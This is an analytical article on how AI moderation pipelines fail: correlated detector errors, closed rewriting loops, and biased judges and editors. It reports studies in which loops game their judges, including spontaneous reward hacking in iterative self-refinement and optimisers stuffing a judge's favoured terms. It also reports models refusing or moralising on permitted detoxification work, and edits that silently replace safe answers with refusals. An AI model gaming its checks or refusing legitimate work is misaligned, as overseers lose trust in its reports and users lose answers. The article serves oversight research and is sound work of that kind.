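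Language models often make this choice without mentioning it. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) removed important details from programming tasks. A model solved one task correctly when the task stated that a stack of cards always contains at least one card. Without that sentence, the model wrote a faulty program instead of asking how to handle an empty stack. *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary development, in which a person interprets the specification before anyone turns it into code.

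The evidence that ambiguity causes *shared* failures is weaker than some of this literature suggests. Nogueira and colleagues cite Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment as an example, but Knight and Leveson used a specification refined in an earlier study, and they believed none of the common faults came from ambiguity. Nogueira's own contest problems were precisely specified, and the failures still overlapped. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors in their study to weaknesses in the specification, yet they attribute the largest group to the circle mistake, which looks more like a geometry error than a result of unclear wording.

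They did find one real ambiguity in the specification, which doesn't settle whether a program should compare one angle or a related one with a limit. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but the experiment's rounded comparisons can give different answers in borderline cases. Programs written by one Gemini model failed for this reason.

Ambiguity can also cause versions to differ. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) reports that models frequently produce incompatible programs when given the same ambiguous request several times. These differences are inconvenient, but they are also a sign that the request needs clarifying. Similarly, a reply that keeps going back and forth between the shop's editor and its re-check is a sign that their criteria differ.

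The effect of a complete gap in the policy is simpler to calculate. If 5% of the shop's unsafe replies express contempt politely, and every check follows a policy that doesn't cover this, at least 5% of the unsafe replies will get through however many checks the shop adds. For the politely contemptuous replies, a(x) and b(x) are both 1.

Keeping teams apart to make their mistakes more varied also has a drawback. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against separate software versions for its 777 airliner because developing them would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. That communication helps to catch errors in the requirements, which all the versions would have inherited.

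### Why the software numbers don't carry over

The tenfold excess in the 1986 experiment is a poor guide to the size of the effect in moderation. The programs failed only 0.07% of tests on average, so joint failures could exceed the predicted rate many times over. Two detectors that each miss 8% can jointly miss at most 8%, which is 12.5 times the 0.64% expected if their misses were independent. If each misses 65%, like the filter that Hu and colleagues tested, the joint miss rate can be at most about 1.5 times the rate expected under independence. For weak detectors, the individual miss rates are a bigger problem than the correlation between them.

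The software experiments also had a reference program that could settle whether any of the 241 results was wrong, whereas people disagree about whether a sentence is contemptuous. Some apparent joint misses will be the labeller's mistakes, and some real ones will go unnoticed because the labeller made the same judgement as both detectors.

Miss rates also depend on the choice of inputs. Knight and Leveson drew their tests at random, but someone who wants to get abuse past a filter will look for wording that works and reuse it. Suppose difficult messages grow from a tenth of the shop's unsafe traffic to half. Each detector's miss rate rises from 8% to 32%, and the share of unsafe messages that get past both rises from 3.9% to 19%, although neither detector has changed.

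The closest software parallel to detecting and rewriting is probably the *recovery block*, rather than N-version programming. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (Baudry and Monperrus, 2014) describes a recovery block as a block of code with an error check and one or more spare versions. If the check finds an error, a spare takes over. Littlewood and colleagues cite an experiment in which a two-version system of this kind masked about 70% of the failures that the main version would have had alone. But programmers write the spare as another way of doing the original task, before anyone knows which results the check will reject. An editor starts from the rejected text, often with the detector's reasons for rejecting it, and in many pipelines it keeps rewriting until the detector accepts the result.

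## Rewriting until the detector stops objecting

In a *closed loop*, the detector scores a text, the editor rewrites it using the score and any comments, and the detector scores the new version. This repeats until a version reaches the threshold or the attempts run out. PolicyMem and the competition system for removing toxicity both work this way.

Suppose the shop builds such a loop, and a manager wants to know how many of last month's edited replies were still unsafe. Running the detector on them again wouldn't help, because the loop keeps rewriting each reply until the detector passes it. All of them would pass again, whether one in a hundred was contemptuous or one in three.

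Developers also use such loops to produce training data. *BARRED* (2026) describes a way of writing training examples for a company's own guard model. Several model judges check each example, and any judge that rejects it gives reasons. The system revises the example until it passes, or discards it after a maximum number of rounds. If the judges all miss the same kind of error, examples containing it will end up in the next detector's training data.

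### How many delivered edits are still unsafe

As in the pipeline formula, let e be the share of edits that leave the text unsafe, and r the share of those failed edits that the detector passes. Suppose that sound edits always pass, that the editor can retry without limit, and that e and r are the same on every attempt. An attempt can then end the loop in two ways: with a sound edit, which has probability 1 − e, or with a failed edit that passes, which has probability e·r. So:

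> failed share of delivered edits = e·r ÷ ((1 − e) + e·r)

If half of all edits fail and the detector passes 8% of the failures, 7.4% of the delivered edits are still unsafe. If it passes 60% of them, the figure is 37.5%.

Under these assumptions, retrying increases the number of replies delivered but leaves the failed share unchanged. If r is 60%, a single attempt at each of 1,000 flagged replies delivers 500 sound edits and 300 failed ones, and the shop withholds the other 200. With unlimited retries, it delivers all 1,000, of which 375 are unsafe. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* proves a more general version, in which the checker can also reject sound work. The success rate rises with the number of attempts but never exceeds the share of accepted answers that are correct.

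The worse detector would look better in the shop's logs. The loop needs an average of 1.85 attempts per reply when r is 8% but only 1.25 when r is 60%, so someone reading them might conclude that the editor had improved.

Retries do raise the failed share when some replies are harder to fix than others. Suppose the editor fails on 10% of attempts for half of the replies and 90% for the other half, so the average is still 50%. The results below use an r of 8% for both halves.

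| Attempts allowed | Flagged replies that get an edited answer | Share of those still unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 72% | 13% |
| No limit | 100% | 21% |

Easy replies pass the detector after one or two rewrites. The editor keeps rewriting the hard ones until it fixes them or the detector passes them by mistake. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reports this pattern in programming, where models solve easy tasks within a few attempts and wrong programs are more likely to pass on the harder tasks that remain. A low limit on attempts therefore improves safety and saves money, but more customers get no answer.

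Measurements on mathematics suggest that an r of 60% can be realistic. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* analyses data in which eight language-model judges checked answers to a set of maths problems. A judge picked at random accepted 51% of the wrong answers, and a third of the wrong answers got past at least six of the eight judges. Taking the majority verdict of nine calls, each to a randomly picked judge, raised the 51% to 53%. On a set of hard science questions, though, nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. Repeated checking can therefore be worth paying for, but an operator has to test it on the cases at hand.

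The editor also affects r. On a set of programming problems with fixed tests, the share of wrong programs that passed ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early model, to 31% for GPT-4o, and it had a strong positive correlation with ability across 17 models. A team that upgrades its editor should therefore measure r again, even if the detector hasn't changed.

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but in a closed loop the editor receives the detector's objections. That information can lower e, as intended, but it can also raise r by steering the editor towards whatever the detector accepts. Both effects make the loop finish sooner, and they can't be told apart from the detector's scores.

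### RAIL Guard

RAIL Guard's repair tests show how much a rewriting loop's pass rate can rise with feedback. Verma and colleagues started with 4,276 outputs that GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote in response to 1,200 prompts from six fields, including healthcare, law and programming. They tested repairs on the 426 outputs that failed. For the repairs, a separate safety-tuned model received the evaluator's feedback and an instruction to satisfy all eight qualities that the evaluator scores.

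| Treatment | Passed on all eight qualities | Passed on the five "fixable" ones | Average final score | Usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry without feedback | 49.1% | 79.8% | 6.72 | 4.74 |
| Original model with feedback | 60.3% | 86.6% | 6.71 | 4.78 |
| Separate safety model with feedback | 96.9% | 96.9% | 7.24 | 3.65 |

Usefulness stood at 4.70 before any repair, so only the treatment with the highest pass rate made the answers less useful.

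The "fixable" qualities are fairness, safety, reliability, privacy and user impact. Verma and colleagues call the other three structural, because most outputs fail on them whatever the model or field (93.0% on transparency, 92.8% on accountability and 82.5% on inclusivity). They conclude that current models lack the necessary features, such as built-in citation of sources, and that rewriting can't supply them. But so many outputs may also fail because the criteria don't suit them. Programming answers made up 175 of the 426 failures, and correct code has little need for diverse perspectives.

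Rewriting did not raise the scores for the structural qualities, and it lowered the scores for accountability. The safety model's rewrites still passed on the full scale, apparently because their other scores rose enough to compensate. In a moderation loop, an overall score could likewise let a rewrite pass because its tone is politer, even if it still contains a threat.

RAIL Guard's own evaluator decided what passed, and the safety model had that evaluator's scale in its instructions. The safety model's treatment also changed both the model and the information it received, so the 96.9% result doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. The two treatments that used the original model are a better comparison, and between them feedback raised the pass rate by about 11 percentage points. Feedback did not raise the average final score, so the extra passes came with lower scores elsewhere.

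When the original model had feedback, 169 outputs still failed, and Verma and colleagues attribute 112 of those failures to the structural qualities. The evaluator scored another 21 worse after rewriting than before. A loop that delivers its latest version when the attempts run out would send those 21 to users, so it should at least keep the earlier drafts for comparison.

A separate judge, GPT-5.2, scored usefulness, but it was also one of the four models that wrote the outputs. If it rates its own style higher, it would have marked down rewrites by another model. No people scored the repairs, a gap that Verma and colleagues acknowledge. All three work for Responsible AI Labs, which makes RAIL Guard.

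### When people outside the loop score the text

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, used one model as both judge and editor for 23 college application essays. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the essay against a written rubric and suggested changes, and the editor revised it. Three human readers also scored each version against the same rubric, without seeing the other versions. With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose well above the readers' scores, which fell in the last round.

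Sharing a model was not enough to cause this gap. When GPT-3.5 scored each essay without the conversation that had produced it, its scores stayed close to the human scores. The gap also became statistically insignificant when the judge and editor received different amounts of the earlier exchange. With GPT-4 the gap was smaller, and the human scores rose in the later rounds. Both models are old, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current models. The finding about shared conversation is more useful, because a designer can control what each component receives.

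A loop can also find a judge's weakness without being told about it. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several months of running loops that rewrite the instructions of working AI systems, mostly contract reviewers. One judge checked whether a system's reasons for flagging a clause matched those of a human reviewer. It weighted certain terms heavily, and the optimiser began putting those terms into every explanation. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system got no better at finding faulty clauses. This is one practitioner's account, with test sets of 9 to 100 cases, and it concerns edits to instructions, not to outputs. Wahi also warns that an editor that retries in the same conversation accumulates the judge's objections and can end up satisfying the judge without doing the task better.

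A model judge can be reliable on only part of a task. In *Vibe Patenting* (2026), Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues had a model draft patents and revise them over four rounds. When it revised using a model judge's comments, that judge's average score rose from 5.43 to 6.71 out of 10. When it was only asked to improve its work, the score reached 6.33. A patent attorney scored 22 of the study's drafts an average of 1.85 points lower than the judge did, a gap larger than the whole gain from revision. The judge and attorney ranked the drafts similarly on the quality of figures (a correlation of 0.83), though the judge's scores were much higher. On the strength of the legal claims, their average scores were almost the same but the correlation was only 0.10. The judge's feedback might well improve a patent's drawings, but there is little reason to trust it on which of two sets of claims is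 stronger.

Some of the movement in a loop's scores is noise. In *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026), one model reviewed 984 scientific papers and edited them over ten rounds. When the instructions allowed only cosmetic edits, 36% of the papers ended with a higher score and 22% with a lower one. But when the model scored the unedited papers again, 27% scored higher and 28% lower. The cosmetic edits had a small but real effect, and no people reviewed the edited papers to see whether they had improved.

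Random variation in a detector's verdicts matters more when the loop stops the first time the detector passes a reply. Suppose a detector passes a particular unsafe reply on 8% of runs. Over ten independent runs, the chance that it passes the reply at least once is 57%, even if the editor changes nothing.

### Passing on presentation

The shop's editor might satisfy the detector by adding an apology:

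> We're very sorry, but we refused your refund because you people never read the terms.

All the contempt is still there. But language models often apologise when they refuse a dangerous request, so apologies are common in safe replies, and a detector that learned from them may treat an apology as a sign of safety.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 language models as safety judges, using replies to 576 prompts on subjects such as self-harm and misinformation. They paired each reply with a copy that differed only by an addition, such as an apology at the start, and asked the judges which was safer. The right answer was always a tie. They measured each judge's net preference as the share of comparisons that the altered copy won minus the share that the original won. For apologies, the highest net preference was 98%. GPT-4o's was 83%, Command R Plus's was close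 to zero, and the smaller Command R preferred the copies without an apology. Adding invented sources mostly counted against a reply. Judges that agreed more often with human raters were not reliably harder to sway.

Combining judges helped only in part. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant chose the three judges in the best panel partly for their opposing biases. The panel was much steadier than most single judges, but apologies and the order of the replies still affected its verdicts.

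An editor usually rewrites a text instead of adding a sentence to it. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested how rewriting affects safety judges by having a model recast 100 replies in three other styles. People's safety labels stayed almost exactly the same. In one of the styles, the share of harmful replies missed rose from 12% to 36% for a judge called HarmBench and from 50% to 70% for ShieldGemma, but fell slightly for Llama Guard 3. The sample contained only 50 harmful replies, so HarmBench's increase amounts to 12 extra misses.

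The most careful of these experiments found the smallest effects. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) took 600 replies, half harmful and half refusals, and added one of nine fixed texts before or after each, leaving the reply itself unchanged. Eight judges, one of them a simple keyword filter, then labelled each reply safe or unsafe. The researchers counted a changed label only if the judge had labelled the original correctly. For most of the judges, they also compared these changes with how often the same judge's label changed on identical input.

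Most judges rarely changed their verdicts. The largest effect on a language model was on GPT-4o-mini, where one added text turned 19.9% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts into "safe". For Llama Guard 4, a model built for moderation, the highest rate was 12.3%. Another moderation model, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, never changed its verdicts more often than it did by chance. On the two vulnerable judges, additions that altered only the tone flipped about 2% of verdicts, and those that also made a new claim flipped 5% to 6%.

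Asking GPT-4o-mini three times and taking the majority answer lowered the figure only from 19.9% to 18.2%. Shorter instructions that told it to grade only the harmful content lowered it to 1.7%. The original instructions had also told it to ignore tone, so an operator can't know whether such a warning works without testing it.

### Why one study found 98% and the other almost nothing

The main reason is probably that the studies asked their judges different questions. Suppose an apology lowers a judge's estimate of harm by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the judge compares two otherwise identical texts, the one with the apology can win every time. If the judge instead applies a fixed limit of 0.5 to a single text, the apology changes the verdict only for texts that would otherwise score between 0.50 and 0.55, and a plainly harmful reply would score much higher.

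A second test by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant supports this explanation. They asked the same judges to compare replies from two different models and added the apology to one model's replies. GPT-4 Turbo's net preference for apologies had been 97% when the texts were nearly identical, but in this test the apology shifted a model's win rate with GPT-4 Turbo as judge by only 15 percentage points. The shift was smaller for most of the judges.

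The two studies also used different added texts and mostly different judges, but both tested GPT-4o-mini. It showed a net preference of 76% for apologies in the first study, while most of the additions in the second changed fewer than 3% of its verdicts. So newer judges can't account for the whole difference.

A detector in a rewriting loop normally applies a threshold to one text at a time, so the smaller figures are the better guide to a single edit. But the loop stops at the first version that passes, so many of the versions it accepts will score close to the threshold, where a slight change of tone can change the verdict. A system that writes several candidates and delivers the one with the best score is more like the test with near-identical pairs. Zhou and colleagues fixed their nine texts in advance, whereas an editor with feedback can keep trying approaches until the detector accepts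 one.

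## How false alarms become harmful edits

A loop that rewrites until the detector accepts a text can also damage text that had nothing wrong with it. Suppose one of the shop's employees has insulted a customer, and the chatbot drafts an apology:

> I'm sorry that my colleague called you stupid. He was wrong to say it.

The detector flags "stupid", which is a false alarm. If the shop blocked flagged replies, the customer would get a refusal and could ask again. Because the shop rewrites them, the customer gets this instead:

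> I'm sorry that you were unhappy with our service.

The shop has withdrawn an admission without anyone deciding to. The re-check approves the new reply because it contains no insult, and a more accurate detector would also approve it because the reply is safe. The edit's fault is the changed meaning, which a re-check can't detect if it reads only the edited text.

Sharing a criterion also prevents the editor from overruling a false alarm, because the re-check repeats it. Suppose the editor correctly treats the apology as acceptable and returns it unchanged. The original detector flags "stupid" again, and the loop continues until the word is gone or the attempts run out. A re-check with a different criterion might accept the apology.

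Many designs don't give the editor that choice. In *Text Detoxification in isiXhosa and Yorùbá* (2026), the classifier's label alone determines whether the system rewrites a sentence. The competition system built by Lai-Lopez and colleagues directs its edits at words on its toxic-word list, even harmless ones. On Roblox, a rephrased message still counts as a violation, so a false alarm can also count against the sender.

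### Word lists that rewrite names

Simple word filters made these mistakes decades ago. In April 1996, AOL's profanity filter stopped people in the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts because the town's name contains an obscene word. Errors of this kind are still called the *Scunthorpe problem*.

AOL's filter only blocked people, whereas filters that substitute words show readers new text. In 2001, Yahoo Mail began replacing some terms used in web scripts to protect users from malicious code. It changed "eval" to "review", even inside longer words, so "medieval" became "medireview". In 2008, the news site OneNewsNow automatically replaced "gay" with "homosexual" in an article about the sprinter Tyson Gay, who became "Tyson Homosexual".

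Both results would pass a second check against the same word list, because the listed words are gone. A list of exceptions can protect "medieval", but usually only after someone reports the error. People noticed these errors because the results were absurd. A language model's rewrite normally reads well, so someone who hasn't seen the original has little reason to suspect a change.

### Reducing toxicity with a classifier

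Classifiers trained on labelled examples make a less obvious version of the same mistake by treating the name of a group as evidence of abuse. The main historical experiment comes from DeepMind's *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021). It tested three methods, separately and in combination, for making the output of a 1.4-billion-parameter language model trained on web pages less toxic.

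| Method | How it works | Source of the toxicity scores |
|---|---|---|
| Training-set filtering | Removes web pages that score above a limit, then trains the model on the rest | Perspective API |
| Output filtering | Generates up to four continuations and returns the first that scores below 0.01, or else the lowest-scoring one | A separate classifier, based on the BERT model |
| Steering | Adjusts the model's internal activations as it writes | A small classifier trained on those activations |

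Perspective API, a toxicity scorer from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw, also supplied the automatic scores for the results. Welbl and colleagues used the BERT classifier for output filtering so that Perspective wouldn't both filter the outputs and score them. For training-set filtering, however, they used Perspective both to select the training data and to score the results. The two classifiers could still share some errors, because both were trained on online comments that people had rated for toxicity.

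The methods greatly reduced toxicity as scored by Perspective. Given a toxic opening, the original model had an 87% chance of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. Combining the strictest training filter with output filtering reduced that to 8%. For harmless openings, the chance fell from 44% to 1%.

Welbl and colleagues then had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations per setting. They deliberately included more high-scoring texts than a random sample would and corrected for this in the averages. The human ratings improved broadly in line with the automatic ones, so the methods did make the model less toxic.

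The texts that still scored high were a different matter. After strong toxicity reduction, most of the continuations that scored above 0.75 were false alarms according to the raters. Terms for identity groups were especially common among the errors. Of the texts that scored above 0.5 from the model with the strictest training filter, 30.2% contained the word "gay". (That figure counts every flagged text with the word, including any that really were toxic.)

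The classifier doesn't have to get worse for this to happen. Let p be the share of outputs that are unsafe, R the detector's recall and f the share of acceptable outputs that it flags. Then:

> false share of flags = (1 − p)·f ÷ ((1 − p)·f + p·R)

Suppose 100 of the shop's 1,000 daily replies are unsafe, and the detector flags 80% of those and 2% of the rest. It raises 98 flags, of which 18 are false. If the shop switches to a better chatbot that writes only 5 unsafe replies a day, the same detector raises about 24 flags, of which 20 are false. The number of spoiled replies has hardly changed, but most of the replies the editor rewrites were already acceptable.

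This had already happened in the pipeline that Hu and colleagues tested, where 104 of the 120 flagged responses were both safe and relevant.

#### Losses on text by and about minority groups

Welbl and colleagues also measured *loss*, a number that rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. Before filtering, their model had almost the same loss on Wikipedia sentences about female actors (3.414) and male actors (3.412). Filtering the training set raised the loss more for sentences about female actors. Sentences about Hispanic Americans started with a lower loss than those about European Americans, but their loss rose the most of any ethnic group tested.

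The same happened with African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. The model was already worse at predicting tweets in this dialect than in what the researchers call White-aligned English, and filtering widened the gap.

The automatic scores also suggested that the model wrote more toxic text in response to tweets in African American English. With the original model, the chance of at least one toxic continuation was 72% for African American English and 59% for White-aligned English. With the strictest training filter, those figures fell to 22% and 14%. Human raters did not see this gap. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the original model's continuations an average toxicity of 0.11 for African American English and 0.10 for White-aligned English, and the filtered model's 0.02 and 0.04. They rated only 100 continuations for each combination of model and dialect, so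 a small difference could have gone unnoticed.

Output filtering is the closest of the three methods to a detect-and-rewrite pipeline, and it seemed to affect all groups about equally. But Welbl and colleagues prove that loss is a poor test of such a filter. If the filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, the loss per token (a word or part of a word) on a text of n tokens can rise by no more than:

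> −ln(ε) ÷ n

A filter that discarded three out of four texts about women and none about men would therefore add at most 0.07 per token on 20-token texts. This kind of average can look reassuring even when the filter discards most of the texts about one group.

### Dialect and identity terms

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, ran a similar experiment on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Besides steering and output filtering, they tried training the model further on non-toxic comments and using GeDi, which combines GPT-2's predictions with those of a smaller model trained on non-toxic data.

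Perplexity rises as prediction gets worse, and it grows exponentially with loss. The tweets used to compare dialects and identity terms were all non-toxic. Steering multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on White-aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

The gap grew with the strength of the treatment. Before GeDi, perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English, and at the strongest setting it was almost 400 times as high. Perplexity is exponential in loss, and the gap in loss grew from about 1.1 to 6.0, so the ratio doesn't mean the text was 400 times worse. Xu and colleagues used a much milder setting for their main comparison, because GeDi's default made perplexity nearly infinite.

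Crowdworkers then compared continuations from the treated models with those from the original GPT-2, using 50 prompts in each dialect. All four methods reduced toxicity. But the quality of the treated models' writing dropped more when the prompt was in African American English, and their continuations tended to drift off topic. With these prompts, crowdworkers preferred GeDi's continuation for staying on topic half as often as with White-aligned prompts.

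Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labels. Raters who don't know the dialect mistake it for abuse. Many toxic comments also attack minorities, so the names of those groups appear disproportionately often in text labelled toxic. A classifier trained on such labels learns to associate both the dialect and the names with toxicity.

Earlier research supports this explanation. A review, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), describes a 2019 study in which models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. Human raters became less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in, so at least part of the error came from the labelling. Xu and colleagues didn't repeat their own experiment with corrected labels, so their results don't show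 how much of the damage correcting the labels would prevent.

### What carries over to rewriting

Both experiments, by Welbl and Xu and their colleagues, changed what a model was likely to write or chose among its drafts, rather than rewriting finished text. Training and steering can affect everything a model produces, whereas a detect-and-rewrite pipeline leaves unflagged text alone. The increases in loss and perplexity therefore can't be used to predict how many acceptable messages a pipeline will spoil. The models were also small and old, and a current editor is much less likely to produce nonsense.

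The classifier's errors carry over into the edits when a pipeline uses the same kind of classifier to decide what to edit. Suppose a customer asks the shop's chatbot for a card for two grooms, and it drafts "Yes, we have wedding cards for gay couples." If the detector has learned to associate "gay" with abuse, the editor might return "Yes, we have wedding cards for all couples." The edited reply passes the re-check, but the customer still doesn't know whether the shop has a card for two grooms.

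A single sentence like this does little harm. But the errors aren't spread evenly, so the same customers would keep getting vaguer answers than everyone else.

### Guard models in 2025 and 2026

Newer moderation systems still make identity and dialect errors. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial services in 2024, including those of OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and found that they often relied on group names such as "black" to predict hate speech. In one test, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were acceptable, so it must have flagged at least 185 acceptable texts.

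Other services made the opposite error on the same dataset, much of which is hateful text without slurs. Perspective flagged only 1.2% of the acceptable texts but missed 75% of the hateful ones. A detector that depends on particular words can miss politely worded contempt for a group and also flag a harmless mention of that group.

Adjusting the detector's threshold won't necessarily remove the disparity in false alarms between dialects. In *How AI Fails* (2025), a toxicity model flagged more harmless posts in African American English than in standard American English at every threshold except the extremes.

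Unfamiliar spelling doesn't fully explain such results either. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested the text filters of image generators on prompts rewritten in several dialects and on prompts with random typos that changed the text by a similar amount. The typos made almost no difference, while dialect grammar often changed the filters' performance substantially, though the effect of Indian English was close to zero.

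Perspective is being retired, and platforms are moving to language models that can read a written policy. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested whether such models can recognise *reclaimed* slurs, which members of a group use among themselves with pride or affection. The test used 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community labelled each post, and about 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses.

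None of the four moderation systems and four general-purpose models tested agreed reliably with the community's judgement. All did worst on the slur reclaimed by Black speakers. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post, though its developers built it for chatbot conversations and these were social media posts. Only two systems, both given definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use, were more accurate than labelling every post as reclaimed.

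Llama Guard 3 made these errors despite a sound policy, which prohibits text that demeans people because of characteristics such as race. Chance and Chang argue that reclaimed uses don't meet that definition, yet the model often flagged them as hate.

When Chance and Chang changed ShieldGemma's policy text so that reclaimed language was not a violation, its average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. It raised fewer false alarms, but the risk of missing real abuse increased. Chance and Chang conclude that the model hadn't become better at telling the two kinds of post apart, although scores fell about twice as far for reclaimed posts.

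Reclaimed slurs are an unusually hard case because their meaning depends on who is speaking. The general-purpose models in the study, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are also well behind current models. The results show that the problem persists in guard models that companies can still choose, but not how well the newest models would do.

### Bias in the editor

An editor can treat groups differently even when the detector is right. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine language models to detoxify hate speech while preserving its meaning. Depending on the model and dataset, the models refused or added moral commentary in 3% to 32% of cases. To see which groups were most affected, Im and colleagues calculated a ratio:

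> bias ratio = category's share of the refusals ÷ category's share of the dataset

A ratio above 1 means that texts in a category are overrepresented among the refusals. The ratio was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion and 0.81 for gender. Refused texts also tended to be more toxic, and the ratio doesn't adjust for toxicity, so the subject may not explain the whole difference. In a pipeline, such a refusal could block a message instead of editing it, or insert a lecture into the delivered message.

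All of those texts were toxic. When a false alarm sends acceptable text to an editor, the main risk is that the editor changes more than the flagged words. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gave six models the start of a tweet in African American English and two ways to continue it. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six chose "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room". Across the dataset, most of the models chose the standard version more often, but Gemma 3 chose the matching dialect 63% of the time. A language model wrote the standard versions, which may have made them easier for other models to predict.

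*Voice Under Revision* (2026) tested how models rewrite personal stories. Models from three companies used longer words and fewer first-person pronouns than the original writers. They changed transcripts of people speaking the most. Instructions to preserve the writer's voice reduced the changes by only about a third. If a detector wrongly flags an informal message, an editor like these models may remove much of the message's character along with the flagged word.

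Neither study involved a safety filter, but the pipeline Hu and colleagues tested did. Of the 109 edits they examined, 37 kept the substance of the answer but cut its average length from 382 words to 248. The other 72 replaced the answer with a refusal, and the average length fell from 326 words to 61. These examples probably came from the 120 flagged responses, of which only 16 were harmful. If so, at least 56 of the refusals replaced an answer that people had judged safe.

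Some of those refusals may have been reasonable, since 94 of the 120 flagged responses answered harmful prompts. Others removed information the user needed, such as the details of a crisis line in several conversations related to self-harm. The pipeline's scores don't reflect that loss. An edited answer counts as useful if it is safe and at least somewhat relevant, and a refusal that refers to the user's request can meet that standard. To find such losses, someone has to compare the edit with the original, or run clean text through the editor and see what it changes.

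## Whether a different model gives an independent check

A common remedy for shared mistakes is to give each job to a different model. The shop could buy its detector from one company, its editor from another and its re-check from a third, hoping that each will catch the others' mistakes.

Whether a different model catches what the detector missed depends on why the detector missed it. If the chatbot writes "Well done, you almost managed to fill in the form" and the detector mistakes the sarcasm for praise, a second model might read the sentence correctly, although models from different companies learn from much the same web text and may share the weakness. The detector passes "You people never read the terms" because the shop's policy doesn't cover contempt without rude words, so any other model that follows the policy faithfully will pass it too.

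### Counting shared mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, take the questions that two models both get wrong and calculate how often their wrong answers match:

> agreement when both err = questions with the same wrong answer from both ÷ questions both get wrong

Suppose two detectors classify 100 replies as acceptable, insult, threat or personal data. The first gets 12 wrong and the second gets 10 wrong, including 6 that both get wrong. For 4 of those 6, both detectors chose the same wrong class, so their agreement on these shared errors is 4 ÷ 6, or 67%. Each reply has three wrong classes, so detectors that picked among them at random would agree a third of the time.

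This measure is not useful for detectors that return only "safe" or "unsafe". Each reply has only one possible wrong answer, so two such detectors always agree when both are wrong, however rarely that happens. The useful measure is how often both are wrong, which in the example is 6 replies, compared with 1.2 expected if their errors were independent.

Raw agreement, the share of all verdicts that match, can also mislead, because accurate detectors agree mostly by both being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called κp:

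> κp = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their errors were independent. For safe-or-unsafe verdicts from detectors with accuracies a₁ and a₂, it is a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂). A κp of 0 means the models agree no more than chance, and 1 is the maximum. The full version of κp uses the probability each model gives to each answer, so a model that is 51% sure a text is unsafe counts as almost identical to one that is 49% sure.

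| | Accuracy of each detector | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | κp | Share of one detector's errors that the other repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate pair | 95% | 93% | 90.5% | 0.26 | 30% |
| Weaker pair | 70% | 80% | 58% | 0.52 | 67% |

Each detector in the accurate pair repeats less than a third of the other's mistakes, compared with two thirds in the weaker pair, even though the accurate pair agrees more often overall.

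Agreement is also high when almost every text gets the same label. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six language models judge the safety of the same responses in six languages. On advice in regulated fields such as finance, the model Command-A's safety verdicts matched across languages 98.7% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was only 0.09.

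### How alike the models are

Kim and colleagues' largest datasets came from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. One covered 349 models answering 12,032 questions, and the other covered 71 models answering 14,042. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random choice among the wrong options would have produced 13% and 33%. Some of that excess probably comes from the questions, because models that get a question wrong tend to pick its most plausible wrong option.

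On the first leaderboard, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher when models shared a developer and 7.6 points higher when they shared an architecture. On the second, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, while having a model one standard deviation more accurate than average added about 5.5. Accurate models therefore tended to make the same mistakes even when they came from different companies.

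Goel and colleagues found the same trend with κp. They grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. Models' mistakes overlapped more in the more accurate groups, and question difficulty explained little of this. The 130 models are well behind current ones, so the study can't establish how similar today's best models are.

#### Judges that favour similar models

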